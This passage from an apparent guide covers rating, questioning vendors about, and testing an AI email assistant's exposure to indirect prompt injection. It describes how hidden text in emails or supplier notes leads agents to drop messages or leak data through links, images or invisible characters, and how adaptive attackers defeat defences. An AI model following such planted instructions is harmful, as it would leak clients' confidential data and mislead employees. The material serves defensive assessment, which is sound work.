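| Success rate per message | Chance of at least one success in a year | Expected yearly loss if the assistant can send data out | Expected yearly loss if it cannot |
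|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 10% | $19,000 | $1,900 |
| 5% | About 64% | $128,000 | $13,000 |
| 30% | Nearly 100% | $200,000 | $20,000 |

The highest success rate is 60 times the lowest, but the expected loss is only about ten times as large, because once a success within the year is almost certain, a weaker defence can hardly make it more likely. For the same reason, at a success rate of around 30%, the assessor learns little by working out whether it is really 25% or 35%.

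The last column is the most useful part of the table. If the assistant cannot send data out, the worst case is an expected loss of about $20,000 a year, roughly the same as the best case for an assistant that can. Blocking outbound data would therefore reduce the expected loss about as much as cutting the attack success rate by a factor of 60. The firm can check for itself whether outbound data is blocked, but it would need the vendor or extensive testing to learn the success rate.

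The reduction depends on the $20,000 figure for harm from attacks that only distort what employees read. If a firm's staff pay suppliers from the assistant's summaries, one false account number could cost far more, and blocking data from leaving would help less. The firm also has to block every route out, including links and images.

The number of hostile messages is as much a guess as the success rate. At a 5% success rate, the yearly chance of at least one successful attack is about 23% with five hostile messages a year and over 99% with 100. If the assessor can estimate the number from the firm's record of phishing emails, doing so would improve the rating more than adding a second decimal place to the success rate.

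The calculation includes the loss only once, on the assumption that the firm would notice the first leak and disconnect the assistant. If nobody noticed, attackers could succeed repeatedly. At a 30% success rate, six of the 20 messages would work in an average year, and if each success cost the firm $200,000, the total would be $1.2 million. NIST warns that when the same risk materialises repeatedly, the overall harm can exceed the worst single impact.

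The example can also be used to check the statistical objection to the no-credit default. Suppose attacks succeed 0.5% of the time against a defended assistant and 30% of the time against an undefended one, and a silent vendor's assistant has a 27% chance of being defended, the higher of the two figures in the earlier example of 1,000 vendors. The weighted chance of at least one successful attack in a year is then about 76%, and the expected loss is about $151,000. This is lower than $200,000, but few firms would treat the two results differently.

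Evidence of a working safeguard changes the result much more. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. If a detector did catch 95% of the attacks that would otherwise work, it would lower a 30% success rate to 1.5%. The chance of at least one success in the year would fall from nearly 100% to about 26%, and the expected loss would fall to about $52,000. The remaining risk is serious, so Willison is right that the detector doesn't solve the problem, but a firm would be foolish to refuse it. These lower figures assume that attackers don't learn to get past the detector, and testers who adapt their attacks to it would give better evidence of whether that is true.

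To turn the figures into a rating, the firm needs levels it defined in advance. Suppose it calls an expected yearly loss below $10,000 low, one between $10,000 and $100,000 moderate, and anything above that high. The email assistant's risk is moderate at the lowest success rate and high at the other two. Because the vendor gave no evidence of safeguards, the assessor rates the risk high, gives the range as moderate to high, and states that the uncertainty comes mainly from the unknown success rate. The risk for an assistant that could not send data out would range from low to moderate, and the assessor would rate it moderate.

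### Common rating errors

A rating of "Low, no evidence of a problem" would be reasonable if somebody had looked hard for a problem and found none, but when a vendor gives no evidence, nobody outside the company knows whether anyone has looked. This is probably the most tempting entry, because it looks like a cautious reading of the facts.

A trouble-free pilot does not prove much either. In a three-month pilot, the firm's assistant would read about five of the year's 20 hostile messages. Even if each had a 5% chance of working, there would be a 77% chance that none did. If one did work, employees in the pilot might never notice.

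Assessors also write "not applicable" without giving a reason, so the next reader can't tell whether they considered the attack or overlooked it. Sometimes the unstated reason is a misunderstanding. Willison says many people confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into saying something embarrassing, and so dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's concern. An assessor who had to write down "our employees would not try to trick the assistant" might realise that the attack can come from anyone who sends the firm an email. A written reason also helps the firm see when to revisit an entry. If the assessor ruled out poisoning because the contract barred training on customer data, the firm knows to reconsider it when the vendor changes the contract to permit such training.

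The opposite fault is false precision. A spreadsheet will show the middle row of the example as a 64.15% chance and a loss of $128,303, although the assessor invented every input. A manager could reasonably conclude that the figures came from measurements. The same problem arises when an assessor scores likelihood as 4 out of 5 and impact as 5 out of 5, multiplies them, and ranks a risk of 20 above another of 16 as if the difference had a definite size. It is more honest to give rounded figures, a range and a list of the guesses behind them, and this is usually just as useful for the decision.

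The last error is to count the vendor's silence twice. An assessor who has already given the safeguards no credit may still feel that the vendor deserves a worse score, and double the estimated number of hostile messages from 20 to 40. At a 5% success rate, this raises the yearly chance of at least one successful attack from 64% to 87%, although the assessor has learned nothing new about attackers. Adding a point for "poor transparency" to the same risk has a similar effect. The firm may have other reasons to care about a vendor's openness, such as needing prompt warnings of future flaws, but that is a separate risk and should have its own entry.

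## Getting evidence from questions and tests

The assessor first rated the email assistant's risk as high, with a range from moderate to high, because nobody outside the vendor knew how often a hostile email would work. She can revise that rating with evidence about how often attacks succeed or what a successful attack could do. Asking the vendor takes little effort, so she does that before testing.

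It helps to work out beforehand which answers would change the rating. With the inputs of the worked example, the rating drops from high to moderate when the success rate per message falls below about 3.4%, because the yearly chance of at least one success is then below 50% and the expected yearly loss is below the firm's $100,000 line for a high rating. A low rating would require a success rate of about 0.26%. An answer that lowered the estimate from 30% to 10% would therefore leave the rating at high, while credible evidence of a 2% rate would lower it to moderate.

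Each piece of evidence should change only the part of the rating it concerns. A quick, friendly reply isn't evidence for any part of the rating.

### Questions for the vendor

Banks and other financial firms share information about security threats through FS-ISAC. Its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) comes with a workbook that has more questions for riskier uses. The assessor scores the planned use from 1 to 3 in five areas, such as confidential data and integration with the business, and the highest score determines which of three question lists the vendor gets. The longest list is meant for uses such as writing to customers, so the email assistant's vendor would probably get it. The questions fall into seven categories, including information security and the vendor's own suppliers. Each firm has to use its own method to turn the answers into a rating.

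The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) has a section where vendors justify their answers and provide evidence. This is valuable because a bare "yes" takes no effort to write. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports that the questionnaire has 320 questions and accompanies a list of 247 controls, one of which (AIS-15) deals with prompt injection. Vendors can submit their self-assessments to the Alliance's STAR Registry, so the assessor should look there before sending the vendor anything.

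A vendor that receives 320 questions will probably answer many of them with stock text. *Maturing Your AI Vendor Security Assessment Process* (Mannepalli, 2025) recommends keeping a pool of questions but sending each vendor only the few that could change the decision. The eight questions below are an example for prompt injection, with invented answers.

| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
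|---|---|---|
| Which functions have you tested against instructions hidden in content? | "Email text, attachments and shared documents. We have not tested calendar invitations." | "The whole platform has regular penetration tests." |
| Who ran the test? | The name of an outside firm, the dates, and a summary under a confidentiality agreement | "Our security experts." |
| Could the testers change an attack after it failed? | "Yes, up to 50 times per scenario, and they knew how our detector works." | "We block all known attacks." |
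| In how many scenarios did an attack work at least once? | Counts for each function, with safeguards on and off | "Our detector is 99% accurate." |
| Which safeguards are on in the version we would buy? | A list for that subscription, showing which ones an administrator or employee can switch off | A description of the most expensive plan |
| What can the assistant never do, whatever the model writes? | "It cannot send a message until an employee clicks. You can check this in a trial account." | "We instruct the model never to share confidential data." |
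| What have you changed since the test? | The model, tools and data sources then and now, and the date of the next test | "We improve the product continuously." |
| How would we find out that an attack had worked? | "The log shows what the assistant read before each action. You can export it." | "No customer has reported an incident." |

Most of the inadequate answers could be true, but the assessor cannot estimate anything from them. For example, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate if one email in a hundred were hostile.

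The question of whether testers changed failed attacks probably matters most for the success rate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on several defences. On one small open model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded as much as 50% of the time against some defences that fixed attacks rarely got through. An assessor should therefore not use a vendor's 2% success rate in her calculation if it comes from a fixed list of attacks.

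The answer to the question about what the assistant can never do shows whether a limit is a promise about the model or a rule in ordinary software. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defence set-ups against an automated attacker over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that did not fail was a filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, the attacker was looking for secrets planted in advance, and software can detect a known secret far more easily than it can determine that a paragraph of client correspondence is confidential.

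When asked who ran a test, some vendors may cite a public competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's indirect injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a new bug bounty aimed at finished agents as well as models. This is good independent evidence about the product that took part, so the assessor should check that the vendor is offering that same product.

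### When the vendor points to its model supplier

A vendor that answers "Our model supplier handles that" is partly right. *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on OpenAI's automated attacker, describes how the company used the attacker to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection. A vendor that builds on GPT-5.6 gets the benefit, because the resistance comes from the model's training. But the paper also acknowledges that GPT-Red had less practice with images and other media, and with attacks that unfold over several turns. These gaps matter if the email assistant reads scanned attachments or holds long conversations with employees.

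Other protections, like Anthropic's browser safeguards, may not be included in the vendor's product, so VentureBeat advises buyers to have the vendor confirm in writing which published figure applies to their integration. The supplier also hasn't tested the model with the vendor's tools. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises the field for concentrating on flaws in models while neglecting the systems and people around them. The Cloud Security Alliance writes separate guidance for model providers, companies that build applications on their models, and customers.

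The assessor can reply by asking which model and version the assistant uses, which of the supplier's safeguards are active in it, and what the vendor tested after connecting the model to email. If the vendor can answer only the first question, she still knows which system card to read and can use the figure the supplier measured without safeguards as a rough starting estimate.

### When the vendor will not answer

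A vendor may refuse to answer, send a brochure instead, or not reply. In June 2023, three US bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued joint guidance on banks' relationships with outside companies that covers this situation. The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may not share information, or may not have permission to. They advise the bank to document the gap, understand the risk it creates, and consider alternatives, such as getting other information, adding controls or monitoring, or using a different vendor.

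The procedure suits the 400-person firm well, even though the firm isn't a bank. Banking regulators have not replaced the procedure with anything more specific to AI. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the regulators' revised guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

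When a vendor leaves a question unanswered, the assessor records the question, the date she sent it, and the reply or the lack of one, with any reason the vendor gave. She then works out which part of the risk rating the answer would have informed. She cannot credit the vendor's test results, for example, if it won't say who ran the tests. A refusal to say whether the assistant loads outside images hardly matters, because she can check that in a trial account within minutes.

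She could instead use the model's system card, talk to existing customers, or run a test. The firm could also keep the assistant away from outside mail or buy a competitor's product. The regulators allow banks to pool their efforts or use an outside body's assessment, provided that each bank weighs the conclusions against its own use of the product and remains responsible for the risk. A trade association could organize similar assessments for smaller firms, although a pooled test with sending switched off would be of little use to a firm that plans to switch it on.

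A vendor's refusal to answer a direct question is stronger evidence that it lacks a defence than silence in its public documents. A vendor might leave prompt injection out of those documents because few readers care about it, or because the details could help attackers. Neither reason applies when a serious buyer has signed a confidentiality agreement. In the earlier example, where most defended vendors published nothing, a silent vendor had a 27% chance of having a tested defence. Suppose that 80% of those defended vendors would describe their defence when asked privately, while 95% of the undefended ones would give no useful answer. A silent vendor that also gives no useful answer in private has about a 7% chance of being defended. These figures are invented too, and a refusal is weaker evidence if the vendor's contract with its supplier forbids it to share results.

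The rating stays the same because it already included no credit for the safeguards. But the firm now has less reason to pay for its own test in the hope of a good result, and more reason to look at competitors.

### Contract clauses

A vendor's answer describes the product on the day the vendor answers, but a contract can require the vendor to keep the answer current. The clauses below are a starting point for a lawyer.

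| Subject | What the clause could require |
|---|---|
| Testing | The vendor tests every function that reads outside content, once a year and after each change of model. The testers include people from outside the company and may adapt their attacks. The firm receives the method and the counts in confidence. |
| Changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, adds a tool or data source, or weakens a safeguard. New functions stay off until the firm switches them on. |
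| Incidents | The vendor tells the firm within 72 hours of learning that prompt injection has exposed its data, or that somebody has demonstrated an attack that would work on its set-up. The vendor keeps the relevant logs. |
| The firm's own tests | The firm may attack a separate copy of the product that holds only dummy data. |
| Exit | The firm may leave without penalty if the vendor misses a test, or fails to correct a result above an agreed success rate within 60 days. |

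The testing clause requires an attacker who adapts and someone from outside the company, both of which VentureBeat recommends requiring in any request for proposals. The OCC and its fellow regulators warn against performance measures that reward imprudent behaviour. The exit clause could do this, because a vendor that could lose a customer over a high attack success rate has a reason to test gently. The contract should therefore specify the test method as well as the rate, or let the firm choose the testers.

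A promise that no injection will ever succeed is not worth asking for, because no honest vendor could give one.

A firm of 400 people may get none of these clauses from a large vendor with a standard contract. The regulators suggest that buyers with little bargaining power ask whether the contract still meets their needs and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, they suggest looking at other suppliers or doing the work in-house. They add that buyers can sometimes get better terms by negotiating as a group. If the firm can win only one clause, notice of changes is the best choice, since a new model or tool can make all the other evidence out of date without the firm knowing.

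### Testing the assistant

The firm needs written permission before anyone tests an attack on the assistant, even in the firm's own account, because the product runs on the vendor's servers and probably the model supplier's too. Getting permission in a contract is also simpler than relying on the legal protection for outside researchers, which a later section covers.

The test should use a separate copy of the system with the settings the firm plans to use. The testers fill it with invented mailboxes and documents, and put a unique phrase in each document that is supposed to be confidential. If one of these phrases turns up in an outgoing message or a web address, they know that data has escaped and which document it came from. All outgoing messages should go to addresses the firm controls.

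The assessor bases test scenarios on the firm's own work, listing what employees will ask the assistant to do, such as summarising the morning's mail or finding a clause in a contract, and marking each point where an outsider's text could enter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable example. A user asks the assistant to check for urgent email, and hidden text in a marketing message leads the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

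Testers who judged that scenario only by the assistant's answer would record a pass. They also have to check the log of its actions and compare each summary with the original mail.

In a test, the action the attacker wants doesn't have to be harmful. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text could make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as logging somebody's blood pressure during a task about tutoring. They chose harmless actions because a model may recognise and refuse a harmful one even after the planted text has misled it. A firm can copy this safely by testing whether an email can make the assistant create a calendar entry that nobody asked for. It still needs some harmful scenarios, since the rating concerns confidential documents leaving the firm.

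Employees are part of the system too. If their approval of outgoing messages is the main safeguard, the testers can mix drafts produced by successful attacks with ordinary ones and count how many of the attack drafts they approve. The vendor in the model disclosure had never measured this.

VentureBeat advises buyers to set a pass threshold and not deploy any product that misses it. Before the test, the buyer should write down the threshold, the number of trials and what counts as a success. Otherwise, if three attacks out of 60 work, a director who wants the product can easily argue that three is a small number.

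### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that every attack in the test fails. If each of n trials independently has the same chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. If the true success rate were above the bound, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20. The table applies the formula to the firm's 20 hostile messages a year and its $200,000 loss.

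| Trials, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Yearly chance of at least one success at that rate | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 95% | $190,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% | $126,000 |
| 87 | 3.4% | 50% | Just under $100,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10% | $19,000 |
| 1,170 | 0.26% | 5% | Just under $10,000 |

Sixty failed attacks leave the rating at high. The firm needs 87 to reach moderate and well over a thousand to reach low. Small tests also often miss weaknesses in products that resist most attacks. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 0.5% of attacks on the most resistant of 13 models succeeded. At that rate, a test of 60 attempts would have about a 74% chance of recording no successful attack.

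The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and the true rate may be much lower. A rule of no successes in 87 trials would fail a product with a true rate of 1% about 58% of the time. A firm that finds this too harsh can allow one success in about 140 trials, which supports the same bound of 3.4%, but it must choose the rule in advance.

Trials count separately only if they are independent. Sending the same email 60 times measures how the assistant responds to that email, and sending 60 slight rewordings is not much better. Testers should vary the task, the place where the text enters and the requested action.

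The same arithmetic works on published results. VentureBeat reports that browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 129 test environments when Anthropic turned the safeguards on and the model's thinking mode off. Dividing 3 by 129 gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of environments in which an attacker would succeed within ten tries, which is what Anthropic counted. Dividing 3 by all 1,290 tries would give a smaller figure, 0.23%, but the ten tries in each environment are not independent. With thinking on and the same safeguards, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. Opus 5 later also had no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, so the same 2.3% bound applies.

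### Attackers who adapt

Even 1,170 clean trials would be evidence only about attacks like those tested. The formula applies only if future attacks come from the same pool as the tested ones, but a real attacker looks for something the testers left out.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much more often attacks can succeed when they are adapted to the defence. It covers 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Two defences that help a model keep track of its real task had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. More trials with the original attacks would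 have made the low rates look more certain without revealing these weaknesses.

The attackers in this study had advantages that a criminal may lack. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked detectors, they could see the detector's confidence score for each attempt. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors still have some value because they stop careless attackers. But a criminal who can buy the email assistant can practise on a private copy for as long as he likes. Where the study compared people with an automated search, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

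Models have improved since then. A study by Kurakin and colleagues, published in November 2026, tested several models in 100 scenarios, without any safeguards outside the model. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes on what had worked. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when any of three weaker models ran the attack. By the formula, zero failures in 100 scenarios puts the failure rate below 3%. When Argon ran the attack against itself, it succeeded in 13 of the same 100 scenarios within 150 attempts, and in 34 within the full allowance of 320.

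The tests used artificial tasks and harmless goals, so these percentages don't predict results for an office product. They do show that a bound can fail when a better attacker arrives, even if the product hasn't changed. The firm's own testers may be less capable than that attacker. In a smaller trial with Google's outside safeguards on, a freely available attack tool broke 2 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model, while a version of the researchers' attacker broke 6 within 25 attempts.

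A test that finds no weaknesses can therefore justify a moderate rating for a limited time. The assessment should record who attacked the product and how. The firm should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, and at least once a year because attackers' tools will have improved.

Testing safeguards in ordinary software takes far fewer trials, because these safeguards don't depend on how persuasive a hostile email is. A tester can ask the assistant directly to reply, forward a message, send a calendar invitation, load an outside image and display a link, and see which the product allows. A firm that can run only 60 trials should test those five actions first.

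## Writing the finding and deciding what to do

The assessor now has to write up what she knows about the email assistant as a finding, the report entry that covers this one risk. The managers who decide whether to use the product may read nothing else. In the invented case, the vendor has not permitted a test with hostile text, so the assessor has only asked the assistant, in a trial account, to perform the five outbound actions and noted which ones it carried out.

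### Four kinds of statement

"The assistant has strong protection, but an email could make it leak data" would be a poor sentence for a finding because a reader can't tell that the first claim comes from the vendor's brochure and the second is the assessor's inference.

The finding should separate four things: what the vendor states, what is publicly known about the attack class, what the assessor observed, and what she infers. They can be wrong for different reasons. The vendor's statement may be untrue, and what is known about the class may not apply to this product. An observation applies only to the version and settings she examined, and an inference can be wrong even if its premises are true. Separating them also makes the finding easier to correct. If the vendor later sends a convincing test result, the assessor can revise the inference and the rating without changing the rest.

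This is a complete finding for the email assistant, with invented details about the product and vendor.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Text in an outsider's email or document could make the assistant send confidential information out of the firm, or give an employee false information (indirect prompt injection). |
| Product | Version 4.2, connected to all mailboxes, with sending switched on and approval off, as the firm planned to use it. |
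| The vendor states | It encrypts mail, controls access and has an audit every six months. On 25 November 2026, it answered the assessor's questions by writing that its model supplier protects against prompt injection. It sent no test results. |
| Publicly known | Products built on language models are exposed to this attack class, and no complete fix exists. Researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot give away confidential data. That flaw is now closed. |
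| Observed | On 27 November, at the assessor's request, the assistant replied to a message, forwarded one, sent a calendar invitation, loaded an outside image and displayed a link. An administrator can switch off all of these except links. Nobody sent the assistant hostile text. |
| Inferred | A hostile email could probably use any of these five routes. How often it would succeed is unknown. The rating gives no credit for safeguards because there is no evidence that any work. |
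| Rating | High (range: moderate to high). |
| What would change it | A test by outside attackers who adapt their attacks, showing that fewer than about 3% of hostile messages work. |
| Recommendation | Switch off sending, invitations and outside images. Disconnect the legal and personnel mailboxes. Allow the assistant only on office computers, where the firm's web filter can block links to unapproved sites. Confirm changes to bank details by phone. If the filter passes a test, the rating falls to moderate (range: low to moderate). |
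| Search | On 16 and 17 November, the assessor searched the administrator guide, help pages, security paper, audit summary, release notes, reporting policy and public CVE records. None mentioned prompt injection. The appendix lists versions and search terms. |
| Vendor's comments | The vendor received a draft on 30 November. On 7 December, it corrected the frequency of its audits. It disputed the rating but sent no evidence. |
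| Owner and review | The operations director owns the risk. The next review is due by 11 June 2027. |

### Two bad versions

An assessor who let the vendor's documents set the scope might write this instead:

> The vendor encrypts data, controls access and has regular audits. We found no significant security issues. Risk: low.

Every sentence before the rating could be true, and the director who signs the assessment would still be accepting a risk that nobody had told her about.

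A more alarmed assessor might write:

> The assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection and will leak client data. The vendor has concealed this from its customers. Risk: critical.

Nobody has tested this attack on the product. The assessor could defend the word "vulnerable" by arguing that every language model can be misled, but most readers would assume that somebody had demonstrated an attack on this product. "Concealed" is also unsupported, because the vendor may never have considered the attack. If the vendor then produced one respectable test, managers might dismiss the whole report, including its correct observation about links.

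The alarmed version is also less useful for making a decision. Its first sentence would apply to almost any competing product, so it doesn't help the firm choose between products. It gives managers no reason to ask whether the assistant would be acceptable with sending switched off.

### Giving the vendor a chance to correct the facts

The vendor should see the factual parts of the draft and have a fixed period, perhaps a week or two, to correct them. It knows its product better than the assessor and may point to a help page that she missed. The firm can withhold its loss estimates and anything about competitors. If the vendor doesn't reply, the assessor notes that and issues the finding anyway, so that a vendor can't delay a bad rating by staying silent.

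The vendor can dispute the rating, but the assessor should change it only in response to evidence. She should record both the objection and her answer.

Listing the documents searched and the date of the search protects both the assessor and the vendor. The assessor can show that none of those documents mentioned prompt injection on 17 November, but she cannot know whether the vendor has ever written about it. If the vendor publishes a warning on 1 December, readers can see from the dates that the original statement was accurate, and the assessor can credit the vendor for the warning in the next version.

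### Ties to the vendor

An assessor may own shares in the vendor, have worked there, or earn a commission if the firm buys the product. She should declare any such tie in the finding, and somebody else should set the rating if the tie is strong.

An AI system that assesses its own maker's product, or a product built on its maker's model, also has a potential conflict of interest. Its training could have made it lenient towards its maker in ways users cannot easily detect. A firm that uses an AI system to draft findings should name the system and its maker, and have a person check each factual statement against the documents.

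An assessor can check for bias by replacing the vendor's name with a competitor's and rereading the finding. If "has not published test results" now seems too gentle, or "high" seems too harsh, the assessor has applied different standards to the two companies. The check can also reveal unfair strictness, since an assessor who is anxious to look independent may be too hard on the vendor. If the assessor is an AI system, the firm can submit the same evidence under two names and compare the findings.

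The check cannot reveal a biased search. An assessor who spent two days looking for a favourite vendor's warning, but 20 minutes looking for a competitor's, could word both findings identically. She should search the same kinds of documents for every vendor and spend about as long on each. An AI system may also recognise a product from its description after the name has changed, so a second system from an unrelated maker is a useful extra check.

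### The four decisions

The firm can respond to the finding in four ways.

| Decision | What it means for the email assistant | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Use it as planned, with sending on | The firm could bear a leak and values the product enough to risk one |
| Restrict | Switch off functions or keep sensitive mail away from it | Employees can do without those functions or that mail |
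| Add compensating controls | Filter links, require approval of messages, review the logs | The firm can test that the controls work |
| Decline | Buy a different product, or none | The remaining risk is intolerable, or an acceptable version would be of little use |

Mitigating a risk and accepting what remains often go together. Restricting the assistant and adding a web filter, as recommended in the finding, would still leave some risk of false summaries, and somebody has to accept that risk.

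The assessor should not accept the risk herself, because she neither benefits from the assistant nor answers for the firm's losses. The operations director can sign for a moderate risk as its owner. A high risk should go to the managing director, because the operations department would get most of the benefit from the assistant while a leak of client mail would hurt the whole firm. A manager who signs only a risk score may not realise what she has accepted, so the signature should sit beneath a plain statement such as "I accept that an outsider's email could make the assistant mislead an employee", with an expiry date.

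The firm should consider declining if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk, which is David C's test for whether a language model is the wrong tool. To apply the test, the risk owner can identify the worst outcome that the controls still allow and ask whether the firm could bear it even once. A firm that advises on company takeovers might not survive one leaked email, so even a 1% yearly chance of a leak could be too high. An ordinary firm can probably tolerate an occasional bad meeting summary.

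A firm that declines the product can still automate some work. The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggests considering the full range of solutions for repetitive tasks, including cutting back or dropping processes of little value. For example, a mail rule can move invoices to a folder without using a language model, which an email could mislead. But if employees badly want an assistant and the firm offers them nothing, some may paste client mail into a public chatbot, so the owner should compare the product with what employees would do without it.

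### Privileges that drop

David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a language model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who emails the firm cannot search its files or send messages in its name, so the assistant could not do so either while handling the stranger's email. The text might still mislead the model, but the model would have few powers for the attacker to use.

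The rule is expensive. The Record reported that the author of the proposal acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe a version that ordinary software can enforce. Each text has a label (R, t), where R is the set of people allowed to read it and t is its level of trust. After the assistant has read texts labelled (R, t) and (R′, t′), its own label becomes

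(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

After an assistant reads two texts, it may write only to people who are allowed to read both, and the software gives it the trust level of the less trustworthy text. Suppose the assistant reads a contract that only Ana and Ben may see, followed by a stranger's email that anyone may see. Its label is now ({Ana, Ben}, untrusted). If it tries to send the stranger a message, the software blocks it, regardless of what the email led the model to write.

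Because a label can only become more restrictive, reading one outside email could stop the assistant from sending anything for the rest of the session. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore have a disposable copy of the assistant read the email. The copy can return only an answer from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "meeting request", so the main session keeps its privileges. In their benchmark tests, utility ranged from 64.2% to 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These are the designers' own results. Hostile text can also still make the copy pick the wrong answer from the list.

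A firm cannot add such labels to a vendor's product, but it can get some of the benefit by changing the product's settings. One account could read outside mail but not send messages, while another could send messages but read only internal documents.

### Approval by a person

In an approval step, an employee checks the model's actions before they affect the outside world, so its value depends on what that employee notices. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that is easy to miss. A user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so an ordinary approval request gives the user no reason to refuse.

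They tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, each of whom judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
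| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to help, although the gap between the last two screens could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Office workers may do worse, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas an employee might approve hundreds of ordinary messages before seeing an unsafe one.

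In the earlier worked rating, if 5% of hostile messages mislead the assistant and employees using the ordinary screen approve 55% of the resulting drafts, the yearly chance of a leak falls from about 64% to 43%. With the best screen, it falls to about 22%. If 30% of messages mislead the assistant, requiring approval on the ordinary screen lowers the chance only from nearly 100% to 97%. Requiring approval therefore helps most in a product that already resists most attacks.

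Frequent approval requests also wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

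The usual remedy is to ask for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo the harm. It blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. For the email assistant, the firm might block automatic forwarding, let the assistant label messages, and require approval for every message sent.

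*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) advises against exempting messages to colleagues. An attacker could use the assistant to ask an employee's coworker to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. The paper also warns that stolen data can be hidden in invisible characters, which even a careful reader would miss.

### Separating reading from acting

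Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that limit what an agent can do after it has read untrusted text. In one, called dual LLM, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never receives the untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them as sealed variables. The privileged model can issue the command "send $REPLY to this address" without reading the contents of $REPLY, so it cannot follow any hostile instructions they contain.

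CaMeL, a 2025 system by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this further. The privileged model writes a short program before anything reads outside content. The system then runs the program, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records before each action. An email cannot add a step to the program, but it can still corrupt a value inside a permitted step, such as the text of a reply or a summary. CaMeL's stated goals explicitly exclude preventing misleading summaries.

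How much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness depends heavily on the tasks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. They built 60 tasks that all require this and tested defences on them. The table also includes Progent, which checks each action against rules that a model writes and updates, and DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can approve some departures from it. The AgentDyn rows are for agents running on GPT-4o.

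| Defence and test | Tasks completed, without and with the defence | Successful attacks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | 84% and 77% | Not given, and none of the kinds it covers |
| Progent on part of AgentDojo, small open model | 45% and 27% | 25.8% and 4.2% |
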